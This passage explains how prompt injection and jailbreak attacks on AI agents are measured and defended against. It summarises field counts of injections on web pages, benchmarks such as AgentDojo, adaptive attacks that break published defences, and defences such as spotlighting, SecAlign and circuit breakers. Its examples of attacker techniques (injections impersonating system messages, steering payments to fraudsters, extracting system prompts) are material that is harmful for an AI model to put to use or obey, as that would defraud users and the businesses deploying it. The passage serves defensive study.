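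The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The figure also counts attempts, whether or not any model obeyed them.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, did publish counts. They searched pages at 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of the same archive for 3,963 phrases that suggest an injection. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. They found more through two other search services, bringing the total to 15,387, and sorted them all by purpose. An injection can appear in more than one row.

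| Purpose | Injections | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Output random numbers |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | Do not train on this page |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Improve a reputation or ranking | 1,521 | Write only a positive review |
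| Steal information | 13 | Reveal the system prompt |

Nine of the 13 theft attempts targeted the system prompt, and four targeted other secrets. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as an attack, but much of it probably comes from site owners who don't want AI companies to copy their sites. Site operators had placed about 80% of the injections in the archive, and the most common targets were programs that collect web pages in bulk.

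*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes twelve cases, including some involving criminals. One page contained an instruction to send $5,000 to an account on a payment service, and others contained instructions to donate money, buy running shoes or take out a subscription. A site impersonating a betting company presented itself to AI systems as the only trustworthy source. The most elaborate page advertised "military glasses" at a fake discount and contained 24 injections, each hidden or worded differently, meant to persuade an automated reviewer to approve the advertisement.

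Unit 42 concludes that attackers are "actively" using indirect prompt injection as a weapon, but the largest category in its data, 28.6%, only tried to make the model produce irrelevant output, such as a recipe for flan. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2%, whereas in the larger study only about 1% of injections (157 of 15,387) contained destructive or similar commands. The samples differ because Unit 42 used data from its own security monitoring. The company also sells protection against these attacks. It grades severity by the attacker's intent, so a hidden comment telling an AI system to delete its database counts as critical even when the only likely reader is a page summariser with no database.

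The studies also disagree about how organised the injections are. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but that Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and suspected organised tooling. Shared templates are weak evidence of organised tooling, because site owners can copy a popular line from each other without coordinating. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of all injections, including the defensive ones.

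### Attempts and successes

None of these studies identifies a person or company that lost money or data to an injection on a web page. Unit 42's most elaborate example targeted an advertisement review system, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which a page had deceived such a system in actual use.

Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing hidden instructions. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the application preserved the page's structure, because the markup helped indicate what each piece of text was. Many injections may never reach a model, since more than half of those in the study were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends before the page and that an application need not pass on.

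Models' low compliance with crude injections is weak evidence of how they would respond to careful ones. All the studies that scanned the archive began with known phrases, and the EchoLeak e-mail avoided such phrases to get past a classifier. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found tried to replace the model's task outright, but they had searched for wording that does this, so the figure partly reflects their method. A summarising test also leaves out agents, which could send an e-mail or a payment even if only one injection in a hundred succeeded.

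The public web is also the easiest place to look for injections, but it is a poor place to attack a particular person. Common Crawl omits most social media and everything behind a login. It contains no private e-mail, uploaded invoices or company files, so the dishonest contractor's letter would not be in these counts. Google's researchers expect attacks to grow in number and sophistication because AI systems are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can now automate their work. Google has a commercial interest in the subject, but its reasoning applies especially to mailboxes and document stores, which hold the valuable data and which outsiders cannot scan for injections.

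## How attacks and defences are tested

Outsiders can't search private mailboxes for hidden instructions, so most evidence on whether attacks work comes from tests in which researchers attack a system themselves and count their successes. The result depends on how hard they try and what they count as a success.

### One attempt and many attempts

The attack success rate (ASR) is a fraction:

ASR = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

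Suppose every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

ASR after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the bank's assistant resists 99% of attempts, the probability p that any one attempt succeeds is 0.01. A fraudster who makes 100 independent attempts then gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. After 300 attempts, the probability is about 95%. By the same formula, a system that lets through 3% of attacks would still block 100 independent attempts in a row about one time in twenty, so a perfect result on a test of that size can't rule out a 3% success rate.

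Real attempts are not independent. A 1% average could mean that one request in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do. The fraudster could then obtain only 1% of the answers, however often they repeated each request. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts.

An experiment on an agent running on GPT-5 shows how inaccurate the formula can be. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested 80 pairs of user tasks and attackers' goals. They used automated search to write injections, ran the search four times, and tried each injection six times. In one version they tailored the injection to a known user task, and in the other they looked for wording that would work whatever the user had asked for.

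The tailored injections succeeded in 4.5% of runs and the general ones in 4.7%. For 24 independent runs, the formula predicts at least one success on about two-thirds of the combinations. The tailored injections succeeded at least once on about 14%, and the general ones on 30%. The tailored injections kept working on the same few combinations, while the general ones worked occasionally on many. The general injections therefore put about twice as many combinations at risk, which a bank would have missed if it looked only at the average.

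The attack success rate also depends on the attacker's tools. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the model that wrote the injections, the success rate of the general attack against the same agent fell from 4.7% to 0.4%.

### HarmBench and refused content

Researchers often use a benchmark, a shared set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that others can repeat their tests. HarmBench, published in 2024, is a common benchmark for jailbreaks. It contains requests for help with acts that harm the public, such as building a weapon or writing phishing e-mails. Researchers apply a jailbreak to each request and use a classifier to label the model's answer as harmful or not. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used HarmBench to test two defences against jailbreaks.

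HarmBench tests whether a model refuses harmful requests from its user, such as a fraudster asking for a phishing message. It can't show whether a line in a contractor's letter would make an assistant send an e-mail, because that attack requires tools and text from a third party. HarmBench's requests are also public, so a developer can train a model to refuse them without making it much better at refusing others.

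Some models answer harmful requests without a jailbreak, so an attack's success rate alone doesn't measure how much the jailbreak contributed. The AILuminate jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, accounts for this by comparing each system's score under attack with its ordinary safety rating. All 39 models it tested scored worse under attack.

### AgentDojo and agents that read untrusted data

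The usual benchmark for indirect prompt injection is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four workplaces: an office suite with e-mail and a calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has working tools and invented data, some of which contains slots where an attacker could plausibly insert text.

The benchmark has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Researchers pair every user task with every attacker goal in the same workplace, which gives 629 test cases. For each test, they put an injection in the slots and run the agent on the user's task. The cases overlap heavily, so a defence that happens to stop one attacker goal passes every case that uses that goal.

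Ordinary code then compares the state of the simulated workplace before and after the run. In the bank, for instance, it checks whether money went to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection good enough to fool the agent might fool the judge too. They report three measurements:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
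- Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

The two utility figures matter because an agent that refuses every task would have an attack success rate of zero. They also help explain an odd result from 2024, when more capable models were often easier to attack. A weak model could accept the attacker's instruction but fail to carry it out.

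AgentDojo leaves out several conditions that a real assistant would face. Its first version contained only text, so it could not test instructions hidden in images. Each run covers a single user task, so it cannot test an injection that tells the agent to wait until a later request gives it the right tools. The benchmark also puts no limit on the length or format of an injection, although a real attacker may be able to write only in the reference field of a bank transfer.

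AgentDojo's most serious gap comes from how people have used it. Debenedetti and colleagues designed it so that others could add new attacks, and warned that it is easy to build a defence that stops any one attack. But many developers tested their defences only against the few ready-made injections that come with it. Such tests are static, as are those behind FAR.AI's leaderboard.

### Mistakes in scoring

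Code can check whether money has moved, but it can't easily check whether an answer about weapons is harmful. Researchers usually use a classifier or another language model to judge this, because having people review thousands of answers is too slow and expensive.

Hofer and colleagues could measure such a judge's mistakes because AgentDojo's code gave them the right answers. Their judge, GPT-5-mini, predicted from the agent's first response whether an attack would succeed. It caught every real success but raised many false alarms. When the target was GPT-5, only 29% of the attacks it labelled as successes had worked. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the share was 52%.

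The judge was still right in 86% of the GPT-5 cases, because most attacks failed and it labelled most of those failures correctly. But together these figures imply that it would have put the success rate at about 20% when it was really about 6%. False alarms distort the result most when successes are rare, as they are in a well-defended system. Hofer and colleagues used the judge only to guide their search and took their published success rates from AgentDojo's code.

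Automated attackers can also exploit a scoring rule. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking software had to make a model produce a chosen phrase. It raised its score by repeating a string many times, which worked because language models tend to continue repetitions, but the higher score was little evidence of how well the defence worked. The researchers therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. Code-based checks can also fail, and human judges had to settle appeals in the study's competition.

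*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* found that some jailbreaks lower the quality of the model's answers, so an answer can sound harmful but be useless. A judge that checks only whether the model refused will count a garbled answer about chemistry as a full success. A better test also grades whether the answer is correct, which requires questions with known answers or expert graders. Correctness matters less for a phishing message, since almost any fluent text will do.

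### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) tested defences against attackers who adapt to them. Its authors, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that the field was repeating a mistake from image recognition research, where defences regularly looked strong against fixed attacks and then failed against attacks designed for them.

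"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 published defences of four kinds. Three change the wording of the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, and four use a separate detector to screen text. The other two rely on a secret. One of these gives a model a hidden test phrase to repeat and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign that the incoming text has hijacked the model. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

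For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked from four families of attacks, choosing the attacks they thought most likely to work. All four families work by trying an attack, seeing how well it did, and revising it.

| Family | Where the next attempt comes from | Used against |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | The model's internal calculations indicate which changes to the text might help | One defence against jailbreaks |
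| Reinforcement learning | An attacking model receives rewards for better attempts and improves with training | Four defences, including both against jailbreaks |
| Search | A language model rewrites promising earlier attempts | Eight defences for agents |
| Human | People watch what the agent does and think of something else | Defences for agents |

The gradient-based method needs access to the model's internals, and the researchers considered it unreliable for text. The other methods can work from what the system returns, though the amount of feedback varied between experiments.

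The human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text that the platform inserted into the data an AgentDojo agent would read. They could then watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and try again. Shorter successful injections earned more points. The organisers disguised the models' names and did not tell participants whether a defence was in place.

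The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. One detector did somewhat better, but the search still got past it in 71% of cases. The ready-made AgentDojo attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, whereas the search succeeded against the same unprotected model in 75% of cases. A developer who added a defence to GPT-5 Mini and tested it with only the ready-made attack would have seen a perfect score and might have credited the defence.

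GPT-5 Mini was also the most resistant of the four models in the search experiments. With defences added, the search succeeded against it in 47 to 81% of cases, so the headline figure of 90% depends partly on the model. The researchers expected a larger search budget to raise these rates but did not test this.

#### People compared with automated search

The competition and the automated search overlapped on 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defence. The search succeeded on 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario. The human participants collectively succeeded on all 29.

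The comparison favours the people, because it counts a scenario as broken if any participant succeeded. Up to several hundred people worked on each scenario, while the search ran only once, without restarting. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The most successful of them broke 75%, and the search did better than the other two. The result is good evidence that one automated search misses attacks that people can find, but weaker evidence that a typical person is better than the search.

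The competition also shows how much the choice of success rate matters. In one challenge against GPT-5 Mini, only 0.2% of submissions succeeded, but the scenario still counts as broken. In several challenges, submissions succeeded more often with the defence than without it. This probably reflects differences in who took part and how hard they tried, since the researchers note that participants ranged from experts to people who repeatedly submitted weak attempts.

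#### What the figures can't be used for

Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not comparable across defences. They mostly followed each defence's original test procedure, so the benchmarks, models and attacks differ. A defence with an attack success rate of 71% on one benchmark is not necessarily safer than one with 95% on another.

The study also left out defences that make the agent settle on a plan before it reads any outside text. The study's attacks would have failed against these defences in most of the chosen scenarios, because text that arrives later can't change the plan. The results are therefore evidence against defences based on prompt wording, training and detectors as they stood in 2025, but provide little evidence about defences that limit what an agent can do.

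### Whether real attackers could do the same

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *AutoDojo* that the attacker in that study had unusual advantages. The search could use a detector's internal confidence score and the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and the researchers had ample computing power. In their view, the study shows that an attacker could break the defences in principle, but leaves open how well the defences would withstand an ordinary criminal.

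Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed a strong attacker. Security engineers traditionally assume that the attacker knows how a system works, because secrets leak and computing power gets cheaper. By that standard, a defence that can be broken with a day's work on rented hardware is not secure, even if few people currently try. The attacks by Nasr and colleagues often needed fewer resources than the limit allowed. In successful searches, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence.

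The objection is stronger for indirect prompt injection than for jailbreaks, because an attacker using indirect injection, unlike a jailbreaker, usually gets no feedback. Practising on another model doesn't always make up for that. Strings of characters that Hofer and colleagues optimised on the small Qwen model succeeded less than 2% of the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

#### AutoDojo's weaker attacker

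Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to test defences against an attacker with less information. It uses tasks from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and generates new injections for each combination of agent and defence. A language model receives a list of earlier injections and the number of test cases in which each one worked. The model then identifies what might have caused the failures and writes another injection. By default, it does this six times for each target.

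The attacking model isn't given the agent's reasoning, a detector's score or any information about which defence is present. It must write a single injection for users with different requests, so it can't tailor the text to one user. Ma and colleagues consider the remaining feedback realistic, since a criminal who redirects payments can count the payments that arrive.

One study tested ten defences. Two change the prompt, four filter the text the agent reads, and four restrict the agent's actions. The last group includes ROPE, the researchers' own defence. On AgentDojo, they ran 389 cases from the banking, Slack and travel tasks on five models.

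Even this attacker got past defences that had looked perfect. On GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, one filter stopped every ready-made injection but let through 28.0% of AutoDojo's. Attacks succeeded less often on newer models. On Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, AutoDojo succeeded in only 1.8% of cases, compared with 0.3% for the ready-made attack. The error from testing a defence with static attacks can therefore be much larger on one model than on another.

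AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the ready-made attack, mostly against weak defences. This is partly because its rules require the attacking model to submit new text even when an existing injection works better, whereas a real attacker would use whichever worked better.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether extra feedback explains why their results differ from those of Nasr and colleagues. They told the attacking model why each injection had failed and gave it the filter's scores. Its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, apparently because it concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote injections that the agent then ignored. The test covered only one filter on one model, without repeated runs to measure chance variation, but it suggests that hiding a detector's scores may protect a system less than the objection implies.

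#### Requests that leave decisions to outside text

Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much each request left to be decided by the material the agent would read. The table shows attack success rates on AgentDojo for GPT-4o-mini with no added defence.

| What the user leaves open | Example | Ready-made attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Change my address to the one I give here | 43.3% | 32.3% |
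| Details of the action | Pay the bill in this file | 63.9% | 60.5% |
| The action itself | Do everything on the to-do list at this address | 87.5% | 79.2% |

When a request is vague, the attacker has less need to write anything that looks like an instruction. If the bank's customer asks the assistant to pay the contractor's invoice, the assistant has to take the account number from the letter. A false account number there is enough to misdirect the money, and a filter trained to spot commands may miss it. In one of AutoDojo's successful attacks, the filter let through a bill with altered payment details, without changing it, and the agent paid the attacker.

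The evidence for the highest rate in the table is weak, because only four user tasks, making 24 attack cases, leave the action itself open. In AgentDyn, which has 12 such tasks and 114 cases, the pattern held for coding and shopping tasks but not for everyday errands. For errands, attacks on the unprotected GPT-4o-mini succeeded more than 66% of the time, however precise the request was. Ma and colleagues think this is because the agent went through similar steps for every errand, and so read about the same amount of hostile text each time.

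## Prompt wording, marked text and training that help the model resist

The bank can try to make the model itself ignore the instruction in the contractor's letter and refuse the fraudster's phishing request. Adding a warning to the system prompt takes minutes, and marking outside text takes a few lines of code. Retraining is harder because it requires training data, powerful processors and access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A bank that rents its model usually can't retrain it, so it depends on the training the developer has done.

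### Warnings, repeated requests and optimised prompts

The easiest defence to add is a warning in the system prompt that tells the model not to take instructions from documents. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. They generated 1,000 documents containing injections that told the model to reply with a single keyword, and gave them to three OpenAI models. They counted an attack as successful only if the keyword replaced the whole answer. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 60% of the attacks succeeded without the warning, and adding it made almost no difference. The warning helped more on an older model, but many attacks still succeeded.

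Adding a few worked examples of an injection and the right response cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 5%. Hines and colleagues advise caution about this result because the examples can only cover attacks the developer already knows, and it is hard to write examples that don't resemble the test documents.

Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The bank's model would receive the customer's question about the home loan, then the contractor's letter, then the question again. The idea is that injections distract the model from its task, so a reminder should bring it back.

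Software can also write the defensive prompt. In *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2024) searched for a 20-token string that the application adds after the user's message. Their method, RPO, repeatedly picks the jailbreak that works best against the current string, then changes the string to make a refusal more likely. They ran the search on Llama 2 7B, a small open model, with 25 harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak.

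The string also protected other models. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, it cut the success rate of one automated attack against GPT-4 from 50% to 6%. On HarmBench, where four of the six attacks had not been used in the search for the string, the average success rate against GPT-4 fell only from 19.2% to 15.7%. The string slightly lowered the quality of ordinary answers, and models sometimes mentioned it in replies to short questions, which would confuse users.

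Zhou and colleagues also analysed when the protection should extend to new cases. They proved that protection improves for the requests and attacks used in the search, but it may be weaker against a stronger attacker.

### Spotlighting

A warning about "the document" is of limited use if the model can't tell where the document begins and ends. Spotlighting, the method that Hines and colleagues proposed, changes the untrusted text so that its origin is easier to recognise, and explains the change in the system prompt. It has three variants:

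- Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the text.
- Datamarking spreads a marker through the text, for instance in place of every space.
- Encoding converts the whole text into another form, such as Base64, which the model must decode as it works.

Datamarking would change the line "Replace roof tiles and repair gutter" in the contractor's letter to "Replace^roof^tiles^and^repair^gutter" before the model reads it. The system prompt would say that text with this marker comes from a document and that the model must not obey instructions in it.

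When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised documents, delimiting roughly halved the attack success rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. When the task was answering questions about a document, 8% of attacks succeeded against datamarking on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% on GPT-4. Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding did harm GPT-3.5 Turbo's work, because the model made mistakes in decoding, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for highly capable models.

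An attacker who has read the system prompt can defeat delimiting by writing the closing symbol into the document and continuing as if the document had ended, so the researchers advise against using delimiting at all. For datamarking, they suggest a new random marker for each request. An attacker has a 1 in N^k chance of guessing a marker of k characters picked from a set of N, which is 1 in 24.3 million for five characters from a set of 30. The application should also vary where it puts the markers, since an attack written without spaces would escape a scheme that only replaces spaces.

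Hines and colleagues say they don't clearly understand why spotlighting works, but suggest that marking may separate outside text from instructions in the model's internal representation. Google's experiments support a different explanation. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a marker every eight characters into an e-mail's sender, subject and body. The researchers concluded that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection, and expected it to work poorly in some languages. If they are right, the markers may only keep the model from recognising familiar attack phrases, without making it treat the text as untrusted, and an attacker can choose other phrases.

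Hines and colleagues compare spotlighting to a change in early telephone networks that put control tones and callers' voices on different frequencies of the same line. The change prevented accidental interference, but callers could still imitate the tones to make free long-distance calls.

### Training the model to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) presents an OpenAI method that trains a model to give priority to the system prompt, then the user's message, then tool output. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. For example, the bank's assistant should answer in Spanish if a customer asks, but it should ignore or refuse a customer's instruction to waive a fee.

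The researchers created separate training examples for compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across different ranks. The model learned to respond as if the whole request had come from the developer. For conflicting instructions, it learned to answer as if the lower-ranked instruction weren't there, or to refuse when it could not proceed.

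Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in a web page as conflicting. They trained a second model to plant instructions in search results, rewarding it when it confused the original model. They then trained the original model to give the answer it would have given without the planted text.

The researchers applied the method to GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared the resulting model with a version trained without these examples. Resistance improved by up to 63%, with the largest gain against attempts to extract the system prompt. It improved by up to 34% against kinds of attack that they had left out of the training data, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. Writing the same ranking into the system prompt, without training, worked much less well.

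The trained model more often refused harmless questions about its system prompt and harmless messages that looked like jailbreaks. Under the strict rule for outside text, a model never follows instructions in documents, so it can't help a customer who wants it to do what a letter asks, such as fill in the enclosed form. If developers relax the rule, the letter's author gets some control over what the assistant does. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

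The ranking also depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that the training makes a model more likely to follow any text the application has given a privileged tag. A labelling mistake can therefore do more damage than it would in a model without the training. Hines and colleagues' example prompts for spotlighting put the outside document in a system message. A developer who copied that layout with a model trained on the hierarchy would give the contractor's letter the bank's authority.

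### StruQ and SecAlign

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tried to give a model separate slots for instructions and data. Ordinary software joins the two parts with separators made from reserved tokens. It also removes anything from the data that could pass for a separator, so an attacker can't fake the end of the data and the start of a new request.

The filter doesn't stop the model from following an instruction written in plain words in the data slot, which was the weakness of the two-slot GPT-3 model in 2022. So the researchers also trained the model on a mix of ordinary examples and examples with an extra instruction in the data, teaching it to answer only the instruction in the prompt slot.

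StruQ reduced the success rate of every hand-written attack tested to below 2%, but it was weaker against automated attacks. On a Llama model, two kinds of automated attack each succeeded 97% of the time without StruQ. With it, the rate fell to 9% for attacks written and revised by another language model, but only to 58% for attacks found by a search that used the target model's internal calculations.

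*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) argues that StruQ's training was incomplete. StruQ makes the right answer more likely, but this does little to make the attacker's answer less likely, because a language model can produce an enormous number of different answers. SecAlign trains on both answers. In one of the paper's examples, the developer asks for a Python function, the data describes a test for prime numbers, and the attacker injects a question about whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected answer is that dinosaurs are extinct.

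Training minimises this loss, where a lower value is better:

L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) ÷ π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) ÷ π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here x is the input containing the injection, y_w is the answer to the user's task, and y_l is the answer to the injected task. π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability from a copy of the model saved before this training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how strongly the comparison between the two models counts. Training rewards the model for making the answer to the user's task more likely, and the answer to the injected task less likely, than they were at the start. The comparison with the saved copy also discourages large changes in the model's original behaviour.

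At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the right answer and changes nothing else, the loss falls only to 0.66. If it also cuts the probability of the injected answer to a hundredth of its original value, the loss falls to 0.46.

The method needs little labour or computing power for a form of training. Software builds each example by adding a question from one ordinary training example to the data of another, so nobody has to label anything. The researchers adjusted less than 0.5% of each model's weights, using four processors.

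The table shows the success rate of the strongest attack tried against SecAlign and StruQ on two small open models. The injection told the model to print a fixed word.

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

SecAlign did not reduce the quality of ordinary answers on these models. The test was narrow, though, because the models had no tools and the attacker only tried to make them output a word. The researchers later used an improved version of the method to train Meta SecAlign, a much larger open model.

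### Circuit breakers

StruQ and SecAlign don't stop the fraudster who asks for a phishing message, because the request comes from the user and the model is supposed to treat it as an instruction. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence meant for that case, in which models are trained so that their internal computation breaks down when they begin to produce harmful content. In principle, this should work however the attacker words the request, because the defence responds to the harmful answer rather than the prompt.

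As a model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. Let r be the original model's representation of some harmful text and r′ the retrained model's. Training reduces:

max(0, cos(r, r′))

The cosine is 1 when the two representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Pushing it to 0 moves the model away from the state in which it would normally continue the harmful text. For harmless text, a separate term keeps the new representation close to the old one so that ordinary answers don't get worse. Zou and colleagues often trained on harmful answers with the requests removed, because a model that has learned to refuse would otherwise rarely reach the state they wanted to disrupt.

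The average success rate over nine attacks and the plain requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B. Scores on general ability tests barely changed.

Within weeks, Schwinn (2024) reported in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that his attack had a 100% success rate against these models. The attack changed the numbers that represent the input inside the model, which someone typing into a chat window can't do. He acknowledged that the result might not carry over directly to realistic attacks, but the result cast doubt on the claim that the defence works against any input.

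Circuit breakers are less suited to indirect prompt injection, where the harmful act may look ordinary. Hines and colleagues give the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars, which is harmless when it comes from the account holder but an attack when it comes from a document. Because the content is the same, a defence that responds to harmful content cannot easily distinguish the two requests.

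### Results against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues included six of these defences in their study of adaptive attacks. The table shows their results beside earlier ones, which came mostly from fixed attacks.

| Defence | Meant to stop | Earlier result | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt injection | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Sandwiching | Prompt injection | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
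| RPO | Jailbreaks | 6% on GPT-4, 0% on Llama 2 | 96% to 98% |
| StruQ | Prompt injection | Below 2% for hand-written attacks | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Prompt injection | 2% | 96% |
| Circuit breakers | Jailbreaks | 3.8% on Llama 3 8B | 100% |

Nasr and colleagues produced the earlier figures for spotlighting and sandwiching by running AgentDojo's ready-made attacks. The other earlier figures come from the teams that built the defences. The rows use different models and benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Part of the gap for RPO may come from the change of benchmark, because the 6% is from JailbreakBench and the adaptive results are from HarmBench, where RPO had already done worse.

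The spotlighting result is weaker evidence against random markers or encoding than against delimiters. Nasr and colleagues describe the defence as special delimiter tokens plus an instruction to pay attention to them, which sounds like delimiting, the variant that Hines and colleagues advised against. Nasr and colleagues also say that the tokens mark the trusted text, whereas spotlighting marks the untrusted text.

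One successful injection against sandwiching presented the attacker's action as a step that the agent had to complete before it could do the user's task. Repeating the task doesn't prevent this, because the action appears to be part of the task. Against the defences that rely on training, most of the successful attacks imitated a message from the system. StruQ's filter can remove fake separators but not an official tone. Ye and colleagues found that models infer who wrote a text largely from its style, which may explain why this imitation works.

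The study's human participants also produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching, but these totals don't show which defence is stronger.

Ma and colleagues similarly argue that prompt-level defences make it harder for injections to pass as legitimate instructions, but don't limit what the agent can do if one succeeds. The bank could still use datamarking, since it adds little overhead and should stop crude injections. But a low score in a static test isn't enough reason to let the assistant e-mail any address.

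### Why training on fixed attacks generalises poorly

In 90% of SecAlign's training examples, the injection was an unrelated question or task added to the end of the data. A model can do well on these by learning to ignore unrelated requests at the end of the data, without learning the general rule that it should not follow any instructions in the data. Such a model has not learned to resist an injection that looks like part of the user's task or a notice from the system.

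Researchers who work on image recognition met the same problem earlier. Their most successful response was to generate new attacks throughout training, each aimed at the model as it stood at that moment. Training then looks for the weights θ that minimise the loss under the worst attack available:

min over θ of the average of [ max over attacks x of L(θ, x, y) ]

Here y is the correct answer, or the pair of answers in SecAlign. According to Nasr and colleagues, only this kind of training made image models meaningfully robust, and only against the kinds of attack used in it.

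SecAlign leaves out the inner search and uses attacks prepared before training begins, because the search would take too long. A standard search for an attack string takes more than 30 minutes per example, so a single pass through 10,000 examples would take over 5,000 hours on one machine. The developer would also have to repeat the search as the model changed. Text is also harder to search than images, because an attacker can't make a small, smooth change to a word as they can to the brightness of a pixel.

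RPO shows that putting an attacker in the loop isn't enough by itself. Its search generated new jailbreaks against the current defensive string, and Zhou and colleagues also tested the finished string against attackers who could adapt to it. The most successful of these attacks on Vicuna, an open model with little safety training, worked only 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues then reached a 98% success rate with a stronger method. Training against a weak adaptive attacker seems to have the same defect as training against a fixed list, since it prepares the model only for the attacks that attacker can find.

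### Trained resistance in newer models

Nasr and colleagues did not test the instruction hierarchy. SecAlign tested one simple attack on GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model that reportedly used the hierarchy, and the attack succeeded in 1% of cases. The model was available only through OpenAI's service, which ruled out the searches that had been most effective against StruQ. The result therefore shows little more than that the model resisted a familiar attack.

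Developers have continued to train models to rank their sources. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels and uses preference training, as SecAlign does. Its loss also weights violations by seriousness, so letting a tool's output override the platform's safety rules counts as worse than a conflict between lower levels. More levels would suit the bank, which has to distinguish the model developer's rules from its own, and its own from the customer's requests. The software still has to assign each text to the right level, so adding levels doesn't solve the labelling problem.

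Companies can report injection success rates in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. What such a figure means for the bank depends on how many attempts the attacker had and whether the company left its own filters on. If the filters were on, a bank that uses the model without them can't expect the same protection.

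## Detecting attacks before the model answers

A bank that can't retrain its model can still screen the model's input. An input detector labels or scores a piece of text, such as a customer's message or a contractor's letter. Depending on the result, the application passes the text on, removes part of it or stops the request. Some detectors are a few lines of code, and others are language models as large as the one they protect.

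### Keyword rules and normalised text

A keyword rule compares the text with a list of phrases from known attacks and reports any match. It runs in a fraction of a second, and staff can see which phrase triggered it.

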